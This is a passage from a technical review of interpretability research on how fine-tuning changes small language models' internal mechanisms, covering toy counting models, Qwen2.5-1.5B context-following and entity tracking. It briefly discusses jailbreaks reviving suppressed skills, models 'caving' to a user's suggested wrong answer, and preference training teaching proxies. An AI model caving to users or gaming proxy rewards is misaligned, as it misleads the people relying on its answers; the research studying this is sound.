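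The second kind of toy model has about 3 million parameters, 6 layers and a width of 192, and it learns its skills from data, as language models do. Its training strings of a's, b's and c's come from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly expand symbols into other symbols at random. Each example names a task and a letter, gives a string of 250 letters, and ends with the answer. The five tasks include counting a letter in the last 40 positions and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. The researchers know which skills this model has but not which circuit carries them out, so it allows a looser check than the compiled model.

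In the main experiments, Jain and colleagues fine-tuned both models to count b's, and varied three things.

The first was a misleading regularity in the fine-tuning data. In some of the trained model's strings, the number of b's was one more than the number of a's. On these strings, a model could find the number of b's by counting the a's and adding one. This gives the right answer, 3, for a string with two a's and three b's, but it gives 4 for a string with three a's and two b's. Jain and colleagues call counting a's "weakly relevant" because it solves the fine-tuning examples but not the task in general. A "strongly relevant" capability solves both the examples and the general task.

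They also varied the share of pretraining counting questions that were about b's. When that share was 0.1%, the model counted b's correctly 27.1% of the time before fine-tuning. When it was 30%, the model was right 99.9% of the time. The third variable was the fine-tuning learning rate, set to 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻³ in pretraining.

The table shows the trained model's percentage of correct answers after 10,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. "Ordinary" test strings do not follow the one-more-b pattern.

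| b's share of pretraining questions | Fine-tuning strings with the pattern | Counts b's, ordinary strings | Counts b's, strings with the pattern | Counts a's, ordinary strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 99.8 | 79.7 | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | all | 0.0 | 100 | 17.5 |
| 30% | none | 100 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| 30% | half | 100 | 100 | 94.1 |
| 30% | all | 19.6 | 100 | 41.2 |

A model that had rarely seen questions about b's before being fine-tuned only on strings with the pattern scored 100% on new strings with the pattern and 0% on strings without it, because it had learned the shortcut instead of counting. A model that could already count b's ignored the pattern as long as half the fine-tuning strings lacked it. When every fine-tuning string had the pattern, this model still counted b's correctly on 90.1% of strings without it after 1,000 updates, and gradually switched to the shortcut only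 with longer training.

The number of a's would qualify as an abstraction by the standard set out at the start, because it stays the same across very different strings and the output depends on it. But it is the wrong quantity for the task. A summariser could make the same mistake with position. A model that represents "near the top" could seem to represent importance until it is given an article whose main point comes at the end.

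### The wrapper claim

In Jain and colleagues' explanation, the old capability computes f(x) from the input x. When f is useful for the new task, fine-tuning at a low learning rate leaves f in place and learns a small function g on top, which they call a wrapper. The model then computes g(f(x)). In the shortcut above, f counts the a's and g adds one. When the old capability was weakly relevant to the new task, they could often trace the wrapper to specific neurons or layers in the second half of the model.

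They count a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right answer, even if the model's output is wrong. Probes can therefore show only that a capability has survived in the weak sense discussed earlier, as information that is present but perhaps unused. In most settings it did survive in this sense, since a linear probe on each layer of the fine-tuned model recovered the number of a's about as well as it had in the pretrained model.

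Pruning is a stronger test because it changes the model's behaviour. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss L by roughly

L(0) − L(θ) ≈ −θ × ∂L/∂θ

so if θ × ∂L/∂θ is large and positive, deleting the weight should lower the loss. Jain and colleagues computed this product using the loss on the *old* task, counting a's, and deleted the weights or neurons with the highest values. Suppose the fine-tuned model outputs n + w, where n is the number of a's and w = 1 is the wrapper. On the old task the squared-error loss ½(n + w − n)² is 0.5, the gradient with respect to w is 1, and the product is 1. Deleting w restores the output n and brings the loss to 0.

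The real models behaved much like this. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data with the pattern, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored a model's ability to count a's and lowered its score on the new task. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60%, but only when the fine-tuning data contained the pattern. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so the gain did not come from repeating one common number.

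Pruning is a little like training, because the choice of what to delete relied on correct answers to the old task. But picking 15 neurons out of, say, 10,000 provides only about 160 bits of information, which seems too little to specify a counting procedure from scratch. The procedure was probably still there.

### Bringing the old skill back by retraining

The other test was reverse fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues retrained the model that had learned to count b's to count a's again, using a lower learning rate than in the first round. If the ability to count a's is intact beneath a wrapper, training only has to undo the wrapper, which should take few updates. For comparison, they taught a model pretrained to count b's to count a's for the first time. This is a demanding baseline because that model already had a very similar skill.

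| Starting point | Updates until the model counts a's well |
|---|---|
| Old skill strongly relevant to the fine-tuning task | 100 to 1,000 |
| Old skill weakly relevant | about 3,000 |
| Counting a's learned for the first time | about 4,500, and only at the higher learning rate |

The first result is convincing. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is less convincing, and the wrapper account makes its most specific prediction in this case. For weakly relevant skills, the pruning result is better evidence.

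Two variations made it harder for the old skill to survive. In one, Jain and colleagues trained the model to answer requests for the number of a's with the number of b's. Retraining restored the right answers about as quickly as after ordinary fine-tuning, and probes could still read the number of a's. In the other, pretraining used three task tokens for counting, and fine-tuning on b's used only one of them. Afterwards the model could not count a's when prompted with that token, but it counted them perfectly with the other two, provided b's had been common enough in pretraining. The researchers compare this to jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt gets a safety-trained chatbot to produce what its training was meant to suppress. They add that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by fine-tuning on an apparently unrelated task.

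### When the old capability degraded

The claim that fine-tuning "rarely" alters capabilities applies to learning rates well below those of pretraining, and several settings broke it. (The two kinds of model used different optimisers, so their learning rates are not comparable.)

Fine-tuning the compiled counter at a learning rate of 0.01 taught it to attend to b's while it continued to attend to a's, and gentle retraining restored its original ability. At 0.1, retraining no longer worked because the original pattern was gone from the attention maps.

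The sorting program was more fragile. Every learning rate above 0.0001 disturbed the sorting step in the first layer. At 0.0001, the model kept the sorting, changed only the step that reads off a letter, and got 91.1% of ordinary strings right on the new task. At 0.001, it got 28.5% right. The benefit of knowing the program is clearest here, because from the outputs alone the low score would look like a failure to learn, but the attention maps show that fine-tuning damaged something the new task needed. At 0.1, the score rose to 99.3% even though the sorting was disturbed, which suggests that the model had found another method.

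In the trained model, the probes for a's became noticeably worse when b's had been rare in pretraining and the learning rate was above the lowest. Accuracy on a's also depended on the learning rate. With b's common in pretraining and the pattern in every fine-tuning string, it was 97.6% at 10⁻⁶, 41.2% at 10⁻⁵ and 19% at 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 updates. Some of that loss was superficial, since retraining could revive the skill even in models fine-tuned at the highest rate.

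### Compact and spread-out solutions to modular addition

A capability can survive fine-tuning and still be more or less useful for learning the next task. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied this with networks that add numbers modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. These are plain networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, not transformers. Earlier researchers had worked out the algorithm that such networks learn. The network turns each number into angles on a circle, at a few frequencies k, and adds the angles. Its score for a candidate answer c is built from terms of the form

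cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 31)

and all of these reach their maximum when c is the right answer.

Sager and colleagues produced two versions of the solution. With ordinary training, neurons that received a weak learning signal shrank towards zero under weight decay, a term that constantly pulls weights towards zero. For the other version, they rescaled the signal so that every neuron received the same amount. To measure how widely the work was spread, they used the sizes aⱼ of the neurons' outgoing weights:

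Effective neurons = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 4/2, or 2, effective neurons. Ordinary training gave 154 effective neurons out of 256 and left about 84 nearly unused. Equalising the signal gave 254 effective neurons. Checks on the frequencies and output scores indicated that both networks used the same algorithm, though the one with the equalised signal was slightly less accurate on unseen sums (97.6% against 99.8%).

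The researchers then fine-tuned both networks on new operations and counted how many epochs (passes over the training data) each needed to reach 90% accuracy on unseen pairs.

| New operation | Concentrated network | Distributed network | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |
| Addition, then add 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
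| Addition, then a fixed shuffle of the answers | 560 | 464 | 1,308 |

Concentrated networks learned subtraction faster than distributed ones in all ten runs, with the slowest concentrated network taking 800 epochs and the fastest distributed one 1,200. The other experiments suggest that this was mainly because the concentrated networks had idle neurons to spare, rather than because a compressed solution is a better abstraction and so transfers better. When Sager and colleagues deleted the nearly unused neurons from the concentrated network, its accuracy on addition did not suffer, but learning subtraction took 1,204 epochs instead of 652. That increase accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the concentrated and distributed networks.

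The new task also mattered. Subtraction needs the same angles as addition, combined with a different sign, and the idle neurons could take on the new combinations. Multiplication doesn't use those frequencies, and starting from addition slowed both networks. Adding 7 to the result resembles Jain and colleagues' wrapper because it keeps the old computation and changes only the final step. Both networks learned it in about a sixth of the time needed from scratch, and the concentrated one had no real advantage.

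Researchers could remove 62% of the concentrated network's neurons, smallest first, before accuracy fell below 90%, compared with 20% for the distributed network. The distributed network was more robust to random removal. A small circuit in a trained model may therefore reflect the optimiser as much as the task. In a language model with 30 million parameters, Adam with ordinary weight decay left 24% of the MLP neurons nearly unused, while AdamW, the optimiser in Huang and colleagues' summarisation recipe, left 0.9%. Language models trained the usual way may have far fewer of the idle neurons that helped here.

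### Does any of this apply to language?

Counting letters differs from summarising news in ways that could favour the wrapper account. Each question has one right answer, and a special token marks the task, so the tasks never conflict. The compiled model holds the whole capability in a few weights by design, which may make the capability unusually easy to modify with one more weight. Jain and colleagues call their definition of a capability idealised, and say that such work is meant to produce hypotheses, not to explain large models.

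They ran one check on a 91-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned it to stop writing stories with plot twists, then retrained it on stories that had them. The most thorough version of the fine-tuning removed stories with twists and paired the instruction to write a twist with stories that had none. Afterwards, 12% of the model's stories contained twists, according to a classifier, the same as for a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. After 30 updates of retraining, the share was 44% or 56%, depending on the learning rate in fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 updates, it was 81% or 69%, compared with 44% for the control, and by 3,000 the control had caught up.

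Nearly all the percentages in that experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on about 16 stories, and a gap of 13 points would be a difference of two stories. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 updates to a level the control model never reached.

Studies of other pretrained models support some parts of the claim more than others. Jain and colleagues cite two studies from the same period, one on forgetting and one on how models keep track of entities in a text, and say both found that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's capabilities. The Qwen2.5-1.5B case that comes next tests whether fine-tuning reuses an existing circuit.

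The layered form g(f(x)) also occurs in a real language model, though not as a result of fine-tuning. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which reviews earlier work, Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion parameters) works out "four months after October" by adding 4 to 10 with the same circuit it uses for any sum, and later layers then turn 14 into February. The review notes that the addition circuit consists of several parallel computations, each ambiguous on its own, so even a general capability may not be a single unit f.

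Experiments on models of the size discussed here support the importance of pretraining. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed a small amount of the data for a later training stage into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models, and the skill taught by that data survived further fine-tuning better. They extended the findings to models with 1 billion parameters. This resembles the grammar experiments, where the models that had often seen b's in pretraining kept their other skills best.

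The effect of the learning rate is less simple than the toy-model results suggest. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), whose experiments mostly use models of up to 46 million parameters, attributes forgetting to drift on the kind of text seen in pretraining. Training on such text alongside the new data greatly reduced forgetting, even when the model generated that text itself, and this made it possible to fine-tune at high learning rates. A high rate may therefore cause forgetting only when nothing in the training data maintains the old skills. However, both this study and the one on early data measure what a model can still do, and a skill missing from its outputs could remain inside the model.

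The idea that fine-tuning makes only tiny, local changes has the weakest support. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares the circuits of language models before and after fine-tuning. The early layers hardly changed, which fits the view that a capability stays intact while later layers adapt. But many connections in the middle layers appeared or disappeared, which looks more like rewiring than a small addition to existing circuits. The method may exaggerate this because it keeps only connections that score above the 95th percentile, so a modest change in strength can make a connection seem to appear or vanish. The section on human preferences covers a related explanation of DPO, that it teaches a model to bypass an unwanted capability without removing it.

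## How training makes Qwen2.5-1.5B follow the text it is given

A model that summarises an article has to report the article's contents even when they contradict what it has memorised. If an article names a company's new chief executive and the pretraining data named the old one, the summary should give the new name. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) trained one small model in nine ways and measured how often each version followed a passage that contradicted a memorised fact. They then examined the models' internals to see whether training had built new machinery or made more use of existing machinery.

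The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that Alibaba developed and instruction-tuned. The tests ask for a word or short phrase instead of a summary, so a model can pass by copying from the passage. Summarisation models also learn this shortcut.

### Measuring whether a model follows a passage

The main test uses CounterFact, a collection of simple facts paired with false alternatives. In the first pass, the model completes a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" from memory. It got 1,089 of 4,000 items right, and these form the known set. The test needs them because a passage can't contradict a fact that the model never learned. In the second pass, the prompt states a false version and repeats the opening, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The Eiffel Tower is in". An answer with "Rome" counts as following the passage, and an answer with "Paris" counts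 as following memory. The score is the update rate:

Update rate = passage answers / (passage answers + memory answers)

If 1,000 known items produce 500 passage answers, 400 memory answers and 100 that are neither, the rate is 500/900, or 55.6%. Gupta and Gupta used the starting model to choose the known items, then tested every trained version on those same items. They ran similar tests on ConFiQA, which has longer altered passages and free-form questions, and on FaithEval, which is multiple choice.

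Matching words is a crude way to score answers, because a model can mention one answer while giving the other as its final answer. The word match agreed only moderately with a 14-billion-parameter model used as a judge (kappa 0.51). One of the researchers also labelled 100 outputs by hand, most of them cases where the two methods disagreed, and agreed with the judge on 78 and with the word match on 53. Differences between models are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

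### Nine ways of training one model

The table gives the update rate on CounterFact after one run of each recipe.

| Training | Update rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 55.8 |
| GRPO, reward for matching the correct answer | 56.9 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5 |
| GRPO, added reward for citations | 56.3 |
| GRPO, added reward for answers that the passage makes more likely | 57.7 |
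| GRPO on conflicting passages, reward for the passage's answer | 56.6 |
| SFT on ordinary questions (the control) | 58.3 |
| SFT on a mixture of conflicting, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2 |
| SFT with 78% conflicting passages | 62.0 |
| DPO on pairs of answers from ConFiQA | 64.6 |

Gupta and Gupta repeated the first two GRPO recipes with four seeds. The average gains were 0.6 and 1.7 points, and neither was clearly different from zero. The first recipe raised the score it rewarded from 44.2 to 56.3 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several passages, but it had little effect on conflicts. For SFT, the control, which trained on ordinary questions alone, gained 2.5 points. Averaged over four seeds, training on conflicting passages beat the control by 4.4 points.

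DPO's gain depends heavily on the test. On ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs, the update rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. On CounterFact it rose by about 9 points, and on FaithEval only from 68.4% to 71.6%. Much of the improvement therefore seems specific to one kind of passage and question. SFT on the mixture reached 90.4% on ConFiQA without training on it, though only 52 items gave a clear answer. By the judge's labels, 70% of DPO outputs on ConFiQA followed the passage, up from 46%. This share includes undecided answers in its total, so it must be lower than the update rate, but it still suggests that "near the ceiling" overstates DPO's result.

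One explanation for GRPO's weak results is that all eight sampled answers earned the same reward on 61.3% of the training items, so GRPO had nothing to compare. Gupta and Gupta tested this by first fine-tuning on 200 examples to make the passage's answer appear more often. The fine-tuning added 2.3 points, and the same GRPO recipe then added only 0.1. But about 62% of the training items still produced eight equal rewards, so the test doesn't rule out the explanation. Other researchers have improved context-following with reinforcement learning by directly rewarding the use of evidence. The nine recipes also differ in data and amount of training, so differences in the table can't be attributed to the objectives alone.

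### The heads that matter before and after training

The model has 28 layers with 12 attention heads each, 336 in total. Gupta and Gupta knocked out one head at a time and measured how much this changed the passage answer's score minus the memorised answer's score. They ranked the heads separately in the starting model and in six of the nine trained models, leaving out three GRPO variants.

Each trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight heads with the starting model, whereas two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. In a comparison task, the model recalled facts without a conflicting passage, and none of the top eight heads for this task were among the top eight for the conflict task. Removing the conflict heads lowered the score difference on the conflict task by 6.76 and reversed 84.3% of the answers, but it lowered the score on the recall task by only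 0.35. Removing the recall heads had a larger effect on the other task, lowering the conflict score by 1.90.

Copying by induction heads probably does not explain this result. Each prompt repeats the opening of a sentence, so an induction head could copy the passage's answer, but only one of the eight conflict heads was among the ten strongest induction heads. The two most important conflict heads ranked 188th and 333rd of 336 on a test for induction.

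The overlap shows that training did not replace the heads the model relies on for this task. But it cannot explain the gains, because the GRPO models hardly improved and shared all eight heads with the starting model. The size of the weight changes did not explain the gains either. When ten trained models were ranked by size of change, both SFT controls came above both DPO models.

### One direction for following the passage

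The next step was to look for a direction in the activations. Gupta and Gupta ran the starting model on conflicting passages and split the items by whether it followed the passage or its memory. They then averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt for each group and subtracted:

d = mean(h when the model follows the passage) − mean(h when it follows memory)

They took h at layer 21, where a probe best separated the two groups relative to a control with arbitrary labels. They then added αd to h to steer the model, using a positive α to favour the passage and a negative α to favour memory.

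The update rate is misleading for interventions, because an intervention can make the model give neither the passage answer nor the memory answer, and the rate leaves those items out. If steering changed the earlier counts from 500 passage answers and 400 memory answers to 300 and 150, the update rate would rise from 55.6% to 66.7%, even though the model followed the passage on 200 fewer items. Gupta and Gupta therefore counted passage answers as a share of all items in the known set. In one of their own tests, this correction changed the estimated effect from −4.0 to −16.2 points.

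The table uses that share on 131 to 137 known items from ConFiQA. Each random vector has the same length as the vector it is compared with.

| Model | Intervention | With d (%) | With a random vector (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Add, α = 20 | 56.9 | 46.0 | +10.9 |
| After DPO | Subtract, α = −50 | 42.5 | 70.1 | −27.6 |
| After SFT on conflicts | Subtract, α = −50 | 26.7 | 67.2 | −40.5 |

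The researchers computed the direction d before any training, and it clearly has an effect that random vectors lack. The subtraction results are harder to interpret. Activations in Qwen have an average length of about 104, so subtracting a vector of length 50 is a large disturbance. Subtracting d left 41% of the DPO model's answers undecided, compared with 27% for the random vector. It also made the SFT model follow the passage far less often than the starting model, which did so on 46.7% of its items without steering, so it removed more than the gain from training. Subtracting d might lower the starting model's score just as much, in which case the direction would matter for following passages in general but would not explain the improvement from training. In their main comparisons, Gupta and Gupta subtract d only from trained models.

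Adding the direction gives a more direct estimate of its share of the gain:

Recovery = (steered − starting) / (DPO − starting)

On the same 137 items, the starting model scored 46.7%, the steered model (α = 20) 56.9% and the DPO model 75.9%. Steering therefore recovered 10.2 of DPO's 29.2-point gain, or 35%. It added passage answers on 14 items and lost none, and scores on two general knowledge tests barely moved. Raising α to 30 recovered 40% of the gain but shifted the model's next-token probabilities beyond the limit the researchers had adopted, and α = 40 did worse. A reworded prompt that presented the passage as someone's opinion did nearly as well as steering at α = 20, scoring 55.5%. This direction leaves about two thirds of DPO's gain unexplained.

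Gupta and Gupta recomputed the direction at five points during DPO to see whether it changed as the model learned. They compared each version with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for two random ones in a space this large. The update rate on ConFiQA rose from 57.7% to 93.2% in the first 160 of 800 steps and ended at 96.1%, while the cosine stayed between 0.968 and 0.980. Training seems to have moved activations along an existing direction instead of creating a different one. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that a stable direction can't rule out new computation elsewhere.

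Subtraction also lowered the DPO models' scores in larger Qwen models, by 16.2 points with 3 billion parameters and 17.5 points with 7 billion. In Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the score by 19.6 points at layer 15 but only 1.8 at layer 21, so the location doesn't carry over between model families.

The two groups of items used to compute d contain different facts, so the direction may partly reflect how strongly the model has learned a fact, which would also affect whether it follows the text. The model's own preference between the two answers was in fact a better predictor than d of which items DPO would change. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) avoids this problem by using paired prompts with the same passage and question that differ only in whether the model should use the passage or its prior knowledge. According to Gupta and Gupta, the direction found in that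 paper also controlled models that had not been trained on the task.

"Pre-existing" here means only that the direction was already in the instruction-tuned checkpoint, so it could have come from Alibaba's instruction tuning instead of pretraining.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

The best-known earlier comparison, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024), studied a larger and older model, Llama-7B, and three fine-tuned versions of it. Each model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then completes a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Guessing gives 14% accuracy. Fine-tuning on arithmetic alone raised accuracy from 66% to 82% in two of the versions.

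Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads that reproduced the starting model's full accuracy when the outputs of all other heads were replaced with averages. These heads pass along the position of the right object in the list, and later heads use that position to find the object and copy its name. When the researchers inserted activations from a prompt about other boxes and objects, the model tended to name the object in the corresponding position. Position is therefore an abstraction in the sense used here, because it is independent of the names and the output depends on it.

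| Model | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Fine-tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Prakash and colleagues emphasise that the old circuit retains 88% to 97% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy. The arithmetic models already had most of that accuracy before fine-tuning. They improved by 16 points, of which the old heads alone account for 6 or 7, and the rest requires other heads. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, and the added heads did the same jobs as the old ones.

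They then copied activations from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B while both processed the same prompt. Copying only the activations of the heads that retrieve the object's name was enough to bring Llama-7B up to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The rest of Llama-7B could apparently use the improved signal, which would be unlikely if fine-tuning had created a different encoding. However, the copied heads came from the larger circuit, so the test doesn't show whether the gain came from improvements to the old heads or from additional ones.

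### Circuits that grow, shrink or rewire

Llama-7B could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* tests the harder case of a model that starts out poor at its task. Pythia-1.4B correctly answered 18.3% of addition and subtraction problems within 300 before fine-tuning and 79.2% after full fine-tuning. Relative to their number, the connections in its circuits changed two to three times as much as the components.

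That ratio is less informative than it seems, because a component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does. A head that swaps five of its ten connections counts as a 50% change in connections and no change in components. The cut-off described in the previous section may also exaggerate the changes.

A second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers gave a higher LoRA rank either to the five layers whose connections had changed most or to five random layers, a control that Mishra's GPT-2 experiment lacked. Accuracy on the addition and subtraction problems was 82.7% with the chosen layers and 77.5% with the random ones. On number sequences it was 92.2% and 81.7%, but on multiplication and division the difference was only half a point. The experiment shows that the changed connections were in layers where extra capacity helps, but it doesn't show what those layers compute.

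The size of a circuit can also change while the behaviour stays almost the same. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) tested eight models, from the smallest GPT-2 to one with 4 billion parameters, on four short tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning roughly halved the size of the circuits, but it also raised perplexity on unrelated text by 37%, so some of the reduction may reflect a loss of general ability.

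Senthil Kumar then trained models deliberately to use smaller circuits. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining connections by their estimated effect on the task.
2. Cut the weakest, at first 30% of them, by feeding the receiving component an activation from a prompt with a different answer.
3. Train a LoRA adapter until the reduced circuit reproduces the original model's output probabilities.
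4. Keep the cut if accuracy and perplexity stay within 5% of their earlier values, and otherwise undo it and try a smaller one.

The resulting circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those the best standard method found in the unmodified models. The same search without weight updates produced larger circuits in 29 of 32 combinations of model and task. The condensed circuits still gave the original model's answer on a median of 96.5% of test examples. In the median case, all of their connections were also in the larger circuit found in the unmodified model, so training had mainly concentrated the behaviour in connections that already mattered.

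A smaller circuit is therefore weak evidence that a model has found a more general solution, and a larger one is weak evidence that it has learned something new. Fine-tuning on arithmetic enlarged the entity-tracking circuit, while fine-tuning shrank circuits in Senthil Kumar's experiments. These results don't contradict each other, because the two projects used different training data and one counted heads while the other counted connections.

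### A shared circuit for misleading cues

Following the given text can also lead a model to a wrong answer. If a user writes "I think the answer is B", a model may drop a correct answer and choose B. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, they studied it in models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and compared four kinds of cue, including a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer and an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.

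Resetting eight attention heads to the values they had without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers across the four cues in three of five models, all three with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2b, which has about 2 billion parameters, resetting seven heads reversed 80% of the changes caused by a user's suggestion. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the effect was spread over more heads.

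Gupta and colleagues also tested pretrained models, which the study of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not. They reset one attention layer at a time, and resetting the most effective layer removed an average of 51% of caving in pretrained models and 54% in their instruction-tuned versions. Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for the important heads into the tuned model barely changed caving, so any extra caving in the tuned model did not come from new weights in those heads.

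The comparison between pretrained and tuned models depended on the prompt format. In chat format, pretrained models seem to cave less than tuned ones, but four of the six could barely answer questions in that format. In plain text, the apparent increase from tuning disappeared or reversed in three of the four models that had shown one. Fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 general assistant examples, none containing a cue, was enough to make it cave in chat format. The model seems to have begun caving as it learned to use the chat format.

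Reinforcement learning then made cues more powerful. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns in six middle layers between the DPO checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model and its later reinforcement-learning checkpoint. They did the same with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's sensitivity 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. In the larger model, the first random controls moved sensitivity about as far when they included one important layer, and the result did not meet a criterion the researchers had set in advance. Later controls that avoided that layer moved it by less than 30%.

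The circuit seems to track which option the text points to, whether or not that option is correct. In Gemma-2-2b, reducing attention to the cue to a tenth of its original level removed 75% of the caving that cues added and 76% of the accuracy that the same cue added when it pointed to the right answer.

### New meanings on an inherited route

The clearest case of something new comes from Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a security model that classifies Microsoft PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 8 billion parameters. In both models, the same head in the first layer passed the evidence to a few heads in layer 12, though the strongest of those later heads differed. Replacing the activations of four of the layer 12 heads in Foundation-Sec removed about 81% of the average margin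 by which it favoured "malicious" over "benign".

Fetterman then replaced the tokens of suspicious commands with an average token vector and measured the change in the "malicious" score. For Invoke-WebRequest, a command that fetches data from the web, the score fell by 1.60 in Llama and rose by 1.13 in Foundation-Sec, so the same token had counted as evidence of malice in Llama and as mild evidence against it in Foundation-Sec. On a matched set of ordinary scripts, Foundation-Sec was 100% accurate and Llama 95.3%. But Foundation-Sec missed 19 of 153 malicious scripts that Fetterman had rewritten without changing what they did, while Llama missed none.

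Foundation-Sec and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were both trained from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, although Fetterman treats the Instruct model as the base. Foundation-Sec was pretrained further on security texts before its own instruction tuning. The shared route probably comes from the pretrained model. The reversed sign could have arisen in either model's later training, and testing the pretrained model would show which. The evidence for the reversal also comes from only one family of commands, and the other families did not show a comparable divergence.

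### Telling "strengthened" from "new"

The wrapper account of toy models and a study of DPO and toxicity, which the next section covers, also find that fine-tuning tends to leave existing mechanisms in place. But in most of these studies, the starting model could already do the tasks to some extent. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Interpretability* that this matters because a model has no mechanism for a novel task before fine-tuning, so the neurons that seem important then differ drastically from those that govern the fine-tuned model. They propose fine-tuning briefly on 1% of the data and extrapolating from the small change in weights. They report that the advantage of extrapolating over inspecting the briefly trained model directly grows as tasks get harder.

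A fair rule would therefore depend on which interventions the researchers made. A change deserves the word "strengthened" if it passes three tests, each with random components or directions as a control:

- Intervening on the component in the starting model changes the behaviour.
- The same intervention on both models shrinks the gap between them.
- Copying the trained model's activations at that component into the starting model, or amplifying it there, reproduces the gain. The fraction reproduced is the fraction one can call strengthened.

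The second test, which is easy to skip, compares the effect of subtracting a direction before and after training. Suppose a model follows the passage 50% of the time before training and 80% after. If subtracting the direction lowers these figures to 30% and 60%, the direction matters in both models, but the 30-point gain remains. If both fall to 30%, the gain depended on the direction.

Calling something new also requires positive evidence. One form is an intervention that has opposite effects in the two models on the same input. Another is a gain that transfers only with components that had no effect on the task in the starting model. It is not enough for a head to appear in only one of the two lists of top heads, because a small change in strength can move it across the threshold.

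| Case | Evidence from interventions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Following a passage, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Amplifying the direction in the starting model reproduces 35% of DPO's gain. No matching subtraction from the starting model. | Strengthened for about a third of the gain, undecided for the rest |
| Entity tracking, Llama-7B | The old heads account for 6 or 7 of the 16 points gained. Copied activations reproduce the whole gain. | Strengthened, with extra heads doing the same jobs |
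| Arithmetic, Pythia-1.4B | Circuits before and after, and a test of where to put LoRA capacity. No activations copied between the models. | Undecided |
| Misleading cues, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Swapped attention patterns move 61% to 73% of the difference between two training stages. | Mostly strengthened, for suggested answers |
| Security classifier, 8 billion parameters | The same replacement of tokens has opposite effects in the two models. | New meaning on an old route, if the common ancestor behaves like Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |

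The missing test for Qwen2.5-1.5B would take little compute. Researchers could run the starting model and the DPO model on the same conflicting passage and copy the DPO model's layer 21 activation into the starting model, first in full and then only along the old direction d. The full copy would show how much of the gain is present at that layer, and the copy along d would show how much of that part d accounts for.

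## What small models learn from human preferences

Preference training gives a model less information than example summaries do. The model gets a score, or learns which of two outputs someone preferred. Different habits can earn the same score, including bad ones like the run-together words in the Reddit experiments. What people want, what the reward measures and what the model learns can therefore all differ, and high-scoring outputs aren't enough to tell whether they do.

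### Learned feedback patterns

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to infer from a model's activations what it had learned. They define a learned feedback pattern as a change in activations that comes from preference training and improves the model's score on the training objective. They used the activations to estimate how good or bad the feedback on a text should be, then compared the estimate with the actual feedback. If the two disagree, the model may have learned a proxy.

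They trained small models on three objectives:

- **Sentiment.** Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m and GPT-Neo-125m (125 million parameters) learned by PPO to continue film reviews in a positive tone.
- **Helpfulness.** The same three models and Gemma-2b-it, an instruction-tuned model with about 2 billion parameters, learned by DPO from pairs of assistant replies, one more helpful and harmless than the other.
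- **Toxicity.** The same four models learned by DPO from pairs in which the more toxic reply was the preferred one.

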